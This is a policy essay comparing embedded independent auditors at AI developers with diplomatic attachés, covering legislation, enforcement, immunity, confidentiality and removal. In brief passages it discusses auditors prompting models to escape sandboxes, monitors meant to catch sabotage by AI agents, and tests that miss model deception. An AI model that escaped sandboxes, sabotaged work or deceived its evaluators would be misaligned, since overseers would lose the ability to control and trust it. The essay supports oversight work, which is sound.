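California's SB 813 would have used a reward instead of a fine. A developer that met standards set by a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general could have gained protection from liability for some of the harm its models caused. AI Frontiers reports that the bill failed in the 2026 session. Leicht counts California among the states that have adopted independent verifiers, "as of yesterday", but he may mean a different measure or an earlier stage of this one. AI Frontiers is the safer source because it names the bill and reports its outcome.

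The bill would not have obliged any developer to admit an auditor, since a developer that stayed out would have lost only the shield. Connecticut passed a law of this kind in the spring. It sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers, whose certification will help a company in court without fully protecting it. This gives developers some reason to take part if they fear lawsuits, but any others can ignore the pilot.

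Congress has considered a stronger obligation. The FRONTIER Act, which reached the House in July with support from both parties, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers, who would audit how the companies manage risk and report to federal overseers. The bill succeeded the draft Great American AI Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) dates to early June.

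The verifiers would have a more demanding task than Illinois's auditors. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) write in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that verifiers would judge whether a company's framework actually keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, so a company could not pass by promising little. Both have promoted licensed verification for some time, and Freedman runs Fathom, the non-profit behind the model legislation.

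The FRONTIER Act's audit duty would not require resident auditors, because a developer could retain a verifier all year without ever having it work on site. The reports to federal overseers could still make it harder to expel an auditor, because an official would notice if the next report did not come. But the bill has no legal force until Congress passes it, and Leicht doubted that Congress would act in time.

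### External evaluation in the European Union

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is the closest thing to an existing duty to admit auditors. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires signatories with the most capable models to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The Code makes exceptions if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searches properly and finds no qualified evaluator.

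The Code gets its force from the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of these models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Following the Code is the easiest way to show compliance. A company that skipped the external evaluation would have to convince the European Commission that it had met the Act's requirements some other way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that breaches these requirements up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

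However, the evaluators examine a particular model and can do so remotely through an API. A developer could satisfy the Code without letting an outsider see how it monitors its AI agents or talk to the engineers responsible. The Commission's large fines therefore protect a kind of access that most developers already gave.

| Measure | Who has to act | When | Resident or periodic | Penalty for refusing |
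|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The six signatories | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026; set minimum control standards by 31 January 2027 | Neither specified | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after qualifying if later | Periodic, once a year | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California SB 813 (failed) | Nobody; developers could have volunteered | Never took effect | Certification, without residents | No liability shield |
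| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | The largest frontier developers, if it passes | No date until it passes | Audits by a retained verifier, without a duty to house one | None until it passes |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable models | Already applies | Periodic, model by model | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### Pressure from the White House

Leicht thinks the American government could get auditors into developers without waiting for a law. He argues that developers already tend to do what the administration indicates it wants because they are wary of the consequences of refusing. OpenAI and Anthropic would not endanger their stock market listings by suing, and Meta and xAI would not want to damage their relations with the president. The administration may therefore only need to announce that it wants evaluators inside. Developers would start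 to grant access for fear of being compelled to, and evaluation organisations could hire more people because they could count on work.

After an incident, an official would phone the company's chief executive with an instruction to let the evaluators investigate. Leicht would formalise this gradually. The government could sign memoranda of understanding with evaluation organisations, then contract with them. Later, a self-regulatory body, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers, could set standards and designate auditors.

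The accord gives his argument some support, since six companies accepted deadlines that no statute required. So far it shows only that they will agree to hire an auditor. The harder test will come when an auditor writes something damaging and the company wants it removed. If the company shuts the auditor out, a phone call could restore access the same afternoon, while a lawsuit by the Illinois attorney general under SB 315 might take a year. Governments can retaliate about as quickly when their attachés are expelled, as Washington did against Poland in 1985.

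But the official could also choose not to make the call. A company on good terms with the president might expel its auditors without consequence, while one that had annoyed him would not get the same leniency. Leicht concedes much of this, calling the arrangement "not precisely constitutional" and admitting that it replaces one objectionable concentration of power with another.

Secrecy makes favouritism harder to detect, because a developer that cannot read the rules cannot tell whether its rivals face the same demands. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government was not publishing its framework for frontier models and that smaller developers were unhappy about it.

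The administration may also not want to press developers very hard. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them on the day of the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

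Auditors whose access depended on a government would be under pressure to please that government instead of the developer. If METR's place at OpenAI depended on the White House, for example, METR would have a reason to avoid findings that embarrassed the White House, such as flaws in a model that federal agencies had just adopted.

Leicht replies that no better option is available soon, and that he would want any government, even this one, to have some insight into what developers are doing. That is a fair case for a stopgap. The administration could reduce the risk of favouritism by publicly making the same request of all six signatories, so that everyone could see which company had refused and whether it faced any consequences.

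### Purchasing and insurance

The government could also buy language models only from developers that host independent auditors. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). A similar order could set this condition without a new law. The contracts could let an agency stop paying if the developer sent its auditors away, so the developer would know in advance what expelling them would cost.

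This would work best on a company that depends on federal contracts, as Hercules did when Soviet inspectors came to Utah. Other developers could give up the contracts. Agencies that had built their work around one company's model might also ask for an exemption instead of switching. The 2025 order shows how easily purchasing rules can follow a president's political preferences, so the objection to Leicht's phone calls partly applies here too.

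Insurers have less interest in politics. An insurer could require resident auditors as a condition of cover. If the developer expelled them, the insurer could raise the premium or cancel the policy without waiting for a prosecutor or a president to act.

Supporters of insurance disagree about what has to come first. AI Frontiers proposes starting with a law that requires developers to buy liability cover. Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers currently have no trusted outside basis for assessing catastrophic AI risks, so licensed verifiers would have to exist before an insurance market could. The two views could be combined, since an insurer that lacked the expertise could hire METR or Apollo Research. But someone would still have to make developers buy insurance, because a rich company could otherwise carry the risk itself.

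### Promises between developers

Developers could also bind each other. The AI Evaluator Forum wants all frontier developers to embed evaluators, and its letter cites public support from the heads of five companies, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Their pledges in September made it more embarrassing to refuse evaluators, but no company made its pledge conditional on what another did.

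Anthropic's pledge now has some financial backing. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Abandoning the pledge would waste some of that investment, but an expectation to invest is not contractually binding.

A reciprocal promise such as "we will host auditors as long as you do" would probably work badly. Suppose OpenAI expelled METR and Anthropic retaliated by doing the same. OpenAI would lose nothing, Anthropic would be rid of an inconvenience, and the public would have no auditor at either company. When Russia expels a British attaché, Britain can hurt Russia by expelling a Russian attaché whom Russia wants in London. OpenAI has no similar reason to want auditors at Anthropic, unless it depends on their findings.

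A developer would have a reason to keep its auditors if it had agreed with a rival to limit something and both companies relied on auditors to check compliance. Charnock and colleagues mention that embedded evaluators could check whether developers keep future commitments on the pace of development. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic might each agree to cap the computing power used in their next training runs, with auditors at both companies. If OpenAI then expelled its auditors, Anthropic could declare the cap void and start a larger run, and OpenAI would lose the restraint on its rival that had made the agreement worth signing.

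The United States and the Soviet Union had a bargain of this kind at Votkinsk and Magna. It would be harder to arrange between companies. American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, so the government would probably have to approve the deal. A developer that was far ahead might not mind releasing its competitor from the cap, and a third developer outside the agreement could overtake them both.

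### What comes closest to reciprocity

A limit that rival developers agree on and auditors verify comes closest to the restraint that states place on each other. If one developer expelled its auditors, its rival would suffer directly and could respond at once without going to court. No such agreement exists. Compulsory insurance would be the next best option, because an insurer also has its own reasons to act and can act quickly, but no frontier developer has to buy it.

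Among existing sources of pressure, the White House can act fastest, and the European Union can impose the largest fines. But the fines don't apply to expelling a resident auditor, and White House pressure depends on an official choosing to use it. From 2028, SB 315 will provide steadier pressure than either, though its penalties are too small to have much effect alone. Until then, a developer that expels its resident auditors risks its reputation and the president's displeasure, and a company sure of the president's support may decide that its reputation will recover.

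## Where does the diplomatic model fail for commercial firms?

A developer that expels its auditors does not risk losing its own in return, as a state does when it expels another state's attachés. The comparison is also weakened because a company is not a state and an auditor's job differs from a diplomat's.

### A firm is not a state's equal

The United Nations treaty on diplomatic relations rests on the "sovereign equality of States". No American law can make Poland admit an attaché, so the two governments have to agree. A company has no such standing. It has to obey the law wherever it operates, and legislators can tell it whom to let in. For example, Charnock and colleagues note that American plants may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present. The plant is not asked to approve the choice of inspector.

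A government that wants auditors inside OpenAI might still borrow from diplomacy, if only because the United States has no law requiring resident auditors. Until it does, they have to come by invitation, as attachés do.

American law also limits the government's power to enter a business without consent. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with the owner of an Idaho electrical and plumbing business who had refused to admit a workplace-safety inspector without a warrant. The court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it counted only four that it had recognised: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. A developer could argue that AI is not closely regulated. Inspection warrants are fairly easy to get, but a warrant for a visit is an awkward basis for stationing an auditor at a firm permanently.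 Congress would have a stronger legal basis if it required a licence to train frontier models and made resident auditors a condition of the licence.

Officials could also try to get information under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president wide powers over industry. Leicht lists this among the ways the government might overreact to an incident. Officials might get documents this way, but they would not get an engineer's patient help in understanding them.

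The objection is therefore right about governments, which can give firms orders. Where a legislature is willing to act, a statute is better than anything modelled on an embassy. The objection is weaker against an agreement between METR and OpenAI, because neither can give the other orders. OpenAI is much richer, but states of unequal power, such as Luxembourg and the United States, also exchange diplomats. A contract is also easier to enforce than most treaties, since OpenAI could hardly ignore a California judge the way Iran ignored the International Court of Justice in 1979.

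### Who would hold an immune auditor to account?

A diplomat's immunity does not apply in the sending state's own courts, and an attaché also remains subject to military law.

Diplomatic immunity abroad does not protect a person from being sued at home, which can matter to victims. In August 2019 Anne Sacoolas, whose husband worked for the American government at an air base in England, drove on the wrong side of the road and killed Harry Dunn, a 19-year-old motorcyclist. The United States said she had immunity and, after she flew home, refused to extradite her. But Dunn's parents could sue her in Virginia, where she had no immunity, and they settled in 2021.

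A diplomat who is immune from the host country's courts can still be sued at home. For an American auditor at Anthropic's San Francisco office, the host country's courts and the home courts are the same. If Congress gave that auditor a diplomat's full immunity, a developer whose secrets the auditor had sold could not sue in the auditor's home courts instead.

This is a decisive argument against copying diplomatic immunity whole. A functional immunity with exceptions for theft and bribery, and an insured body for victims to sue, would avoid most of the problem. But there would still need to be a way to discipline auditors who are merely bad at the job. In *Imbler v. Pachtman* (1976), the US Supreme Court protected prosecutors from lawsuits over their work in court, partly because a dishonest prosecutor could still face criminal charges and professional discipline. AI auditors have no equivalent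 of the bar, so an evaluator who wrote a careless report for one organisation could join another the following month, and a developer might even welcome a careless evaluator. Legislators should therefore set up a way to strike auditors off before granting them immunity, or at least at the same time.

### Will staff speak freely?

Host officers assume that an attaché will report whatever they say. A general who shows an attaché around an airfield decides beforehand which hangars to open. If staff at AI developers assumed the same of auditors, the auditors would hear mostly rehearsed answers.

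OpenAI's staff had a new reason for caution in October. After the company dismissed Korbak, METR's technical contact there, he said that a security guard had taken his badge and walked him out, according to Forlini. Wang, dismissed at the same time, told those still at OpenAI that if they worked closely with outside safety groups, "you could be next, without being told why". OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about speaking out, but an engineer who thinks Wang might be right has enough reason to keep quiet.

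People distrust attachés because an attaché's government might one day fight the host, a reason that mostly does not apply to auditors. METR has no wish to defeat OpenAI, and some of the people it questions share its aims. ABC News reported that the three dismissed researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

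METR's staff are close enough to developers' employees to raise doubts about their independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of the companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic.

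That conclusion goes too far, since METR found weaknesses at Anthropic that the company had missed. But Gyges is right that the friendships that get engineers talking would worry anyone who regulates accountants. An evaluation organisation could have people who know the developer's staff do the interviews, and have colleagues without such ties decide what the evidence supports.

Another remedy would be for a neutral body to collect confidential reports from developers' staff, remove the names and pass the reports to the auditors. NASA has run a similar scheme for American pilots since 1976, because they were reluctant to report their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration, which could punish them. The FAA waives penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Such a scheme would work less well on a team of five people, where everyone can guess who wrote the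 report.

### Secrets that rivals would pay for

An attaché takes secrets to one government, whereas an auditor may work for several competing developers. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, for example, drew on non-public information from four developers.

Anthropic's handling of METR's latest report shows how much developers worry about helping their competitors. In October, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR's six evaluators could publish their conclusions and that Anthropic could not veto them. Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that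 could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they covered.

Much of the missing evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of ambiguous material they cannot see. Anthropic's reason for withholding this material is better than ordinary commercial secrecy, because its chief executive wants the whole field to slow down and publishing ways to speed up research would do the opposite. Withholding it also protects Anthropic's lead, and an outsider cannot tell which motive mattered more.

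Redaction protects the published report, but the evaluators still know what they saw. Charnock and colleagues distinguish explicit knowledge, such as the details of a research strategy, from tacit knowledge, such as how engineers improve an agent. A confidentiality agreement can stop an evaluator from copying out the strategy, but not from remembering which approach worked. Evaluators can also reveal information through their questions. If an evaluator sees an unusual training method at Anthropic and then asks OpenAI whether it has tried anything similar, OpenAI learns that the idea is worth trying.

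Charnock and colleagues reply that, under strong enough restrictions, evaluators might be less of a risk than the developer's own employees, who may be able to move straight to a competitor. This is a fair point in California, which does not enforce most agreements that stop people from changing jobs. But the same rule could void a cooling-off period in an evaluator's contract, so a statute might have to impose the period, as one does for bank examiners.

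Other industries have ways to show secrets to outsiders. In patent cases, the other side's reviewers may read a company's source code only on a secured computer, without taking copies, and someone logs every inspection. Companies planning a merger put sensitive data in "clean rooms" that nobody may remove material from. Financial auditors routinely work for competing companies, and Ernst & Young has long audited both Apple and Alphabet. The auditing example is only partly reassuring, because unpublished accounts lose most of their value once the company reports its results, whereas a good training method might stay valuable for longer.

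Host states can refuse to share an attaché with another country, but if developers could refuse to share auditors, much useful expertise would be lost. There are few evaluators, and someone who has examined four monitoring systems is well placed to recognise a weak one. It would be better if METR had a separate team for each developer and the teams could pass on information about security flaws but not training methods. The pool of evaluators may grow, but the new ones will not always be clearly outside the industry. For example, Anthropic says it is in early discussions about evaluation with Hugging Face, which also develops AI models.

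### Auditors test as well as watch

AI auditors are supposed to run adversarial tests, whereas an attaché may watch an air-defence exercise but would not fly a drone at the radar to see whether it works. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling capable models to try to escape from a developer's sandboxes, the isolated environments where its agents run. In METR's work on OpenAI's training run, as quoted by Mowshowitz, evaluators can repeatedly refine their searches and experiments to draw out misbehaviour. Apollo Research's whole design is built around verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims.

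The Vienna Convention has no rules for someone who attacks the host by agreement, but cybersecurity does, because companies often hire people to break into their systems. One American case shows that the client's permission may not be enough. In September 2019 two employees of the security firm Coalfire entered a courthouse in Adel, Iowa, at night. The state's court administration had hired them to test its security. The county sheriff arrested them, arguing that the building belonged to the county and the state had no right to authorise a break-in. Prosecutors charged them with burglary and did not drop the case until January 2020.

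OpenAI and Anthropic run much of their work on computers owned by companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. A developer's permission might not cover a test that reached the cloud provider's own systems. The auditors would also want the provider's written consent and a phone number for someone who could stop the test.

Auditors also have to reach a verdict, which takes more evidence than an attaché usually needs. An attaché can report that half the aircraft seem not to fly and leave analysts at home to compare this with satellite pictures. An auditor tells the public whether a developer's claim is justified. Suppose a developer claims that its monitor catches at least 99% of attempted sabotage by AI agents. A monitor that fell just short of 99% would still catch 100 independent attacks in a row more than a third of the time, but it would catch 300 in a row only about 5% of the time. The auditors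 would therefore need to see it catch roughly 300 attacks without a miss, and even that result would apply only to the kinds of attack they had tried.

Auditors and developers should agree before the tests begin on how much evidence will settle a question. Otherwise the developer can call any bad result preliminary, and the auditor may run out of time before reaching a conclusive one. Apollo Research may face this problem now that OpenAI has narrowed its pilot, as EconoTimes reported. Apollo Research has four months, while an attaché who is unsure can say so and look again next year.

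Attachés judge what a host's forces can do, so their judgements differ from auditors' only in degree. The two roles differ more fundamentally in testing, and auditors would do better to take their rules for testing from cybersecurity than from diplomacy.

### Protection that stops at the border

A diplomat's protection is also limited geographically. Article 40 obliges other countries to protect diplomats only while they are travelling to or from their posts or going home. An American attaché posted to Warsaw who drives to Berlin for a weekend of sightseeing has no immunity there unless Germany has also accredited them.

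An auditor who never travels may still be subject to the laws of several countries, because a developer may have its headquarters in San Francisco, a safety team in London and servers elsewhere. If Congress gave auditors immunity, an English judge would not have to respect it. In England a person sued for libel generally has to prove that what they wrote was true, although a company must first show that it has suffered or is likely to suffer serious financial loss. Since 2010 American courts have refused to enforce foreign libel judgments that fall short of American standards for free speech, so an auditor's money would be fairly safe in California but not in a London bank.

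A contract may protect auditors across borders better than a treaty or a statute, because a developer can promise, on behalf of all its subsidiaries, not to sue them in any country. Such a contract cannot bind foreign prosecutors or customers. To protect auditors from them, governments would have to recognise each other's accredited auditors, and the United States, Britain and the European Union could sensibly go first. Until then, auditors could ask the developer which country holds the data before they open it, and run the riskiest tests only where they know the law.

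### Too much government in the building?

Some people fear that if a government backs the auditors, it will end up running the companies. Leicht supports embedded auditors but takes this concern seriously. He writes that the Chinese Communist Party already embeds people across most of the industry, and that Americans are right to see a problem with political officials in the daily business of private firms.

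The Chinese Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any company with at least three Party members, and Chinese law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. In 2019 the city of Hangzhou said it would assign officials to 100 local companies, including Alibaba. It said the officials would help the companies deal with government.

Leicht's answer is to put private evaluators, with no power to order changes, between the government and the developer. He calls this a "libertarian impulse". The private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would sit between them in a similar way.

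The separation between evaluation organisations and the government could weaken. Leicht suggests that the White House might ask embedded evaluators to check whether developers comply with its secret framework. He would give evaluation organisations contracts and consider turning some into federally funded research centres, and he allows that the government might eventually absorb some of them. An organisation that depends on federal funding and checks compliance with secret federal rules would seem much like a government agency to the engineers it questioned.

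A court might also treat a private auditor as an agent of the government. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the constitutional limits on government searches applied to drug tests by private railway companies, even where federal rules allowed the tests without requiring them, because the government had so strongly encouraged them. The Court upheld the tests under those limits. If an official tells an auditor such as METR what to look for in a developer's files, the auditor may be subject to the same limits as the official.

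The comparison with China is still weaker than it sounds. The United States has put officials in nuclear plants and banks for decades without taking over their management. Those inspectors work under published laws, look for particular kinds of danger, and can be taken to court if they exceed their powers. A Party organisation represents a political movement whose interests extend to anything the company does. People should therefore worry less about who pays an embedded auditor than about whether the government can ask the auditor about anything it likes. An official might want to know about a developer's lobbying plans, or why its chatbot criticises the president. The law could confine questions to safety and require the government to publish each request, after a delay if necessary, but Leicht's phone calls have neither safeguard.

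### One removal, under both systems

Two invented cases help show the differences. In the first, a defence attaché reports home that the host country's new air-defence missiles failed most of their tests. A newspaper learns of it, and the host government wants the attaché removed. In the second, an auditor working at OpenAI on the terms that Transluce has announced writes in a draft report that the company's tests miss most cases of deception by its models, and OpenAI wants the auditor removed.

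| Step | Who decides | What it costs | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host sees the attaché's findings | Whoever leaked them | The attaché's sources may face prison | The newspaper's version |
| The host sees the auditor's findings | The contract, which gives OpenAI the draft | Time spent arguing over cuts | Nothing yet |
| The host removes the attaché | The host government, without giving reasons | Probably its own attaché in the other country | Usually that an expulsion happened |
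| The host removes the auditor | OpenAI in practice, since the announced terms have no removal procedure | Bad publicity, if the news gets out | Nothing, unless someone speaks |
| The attaché's side objects | The sending state, which may protest but must recall the officer | A further round of expulsions | Two conflicting official accounts |
| The auditor's side objects | OpenAI's executives, then the foundation's safety committee | Part of a six-week visit | Perhaps nothing until the final report |
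| Someone replaces the attaché | The sending state proposes, and the host may refuse | Months of lost contacts | That the post has a new holder |
| Someone replaces the auditor | OpenAI | The assessment may end unfinished | Perhaps that it ended early |
| The attaché's report survives | The sending state, which already has it | Nothing more | Only what leaks |
| The auditor's report survives | Transluce, subject to OpenAI's cuts | Evidence left behind on OpenAI's devices | Conclusions about released models, and whether cuts affected them |

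A foreign government faces worse consequences for expelling an attaché than OpenAI does for removing an auditor, and it gains less, because the attaché's report has already reached another capital by then. OpenAI can remove the auditor while the report is still a draft and much of the evidence is on company-owned laptops. Gyges complains that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it, and OpenAI can likewise take back an auditor's access.

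Expelling an auditor does not prevent publication, because OpenAI cannot take back what the auditor remembers or the right to say that access was refused. The public could learn more from an expelled auditor than it would officially learn from an attaché. An exit clause would remove this advantage by letting the developer withdraw before publication and block the findings, so that the public would learn only the purpose and dates of the visit. Charnock and colleagues discuss such clauses as a way to persuade reluctant developers to take part. Transluce has announced no such clause, and evaluators should refuse one, since developers with the worst reports would be the most likely to use it.

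OpenAI might be able to limit an auditor's access without removing them. During a six-week visit, it could politely take a week to consider each request for more access until the visit ended.
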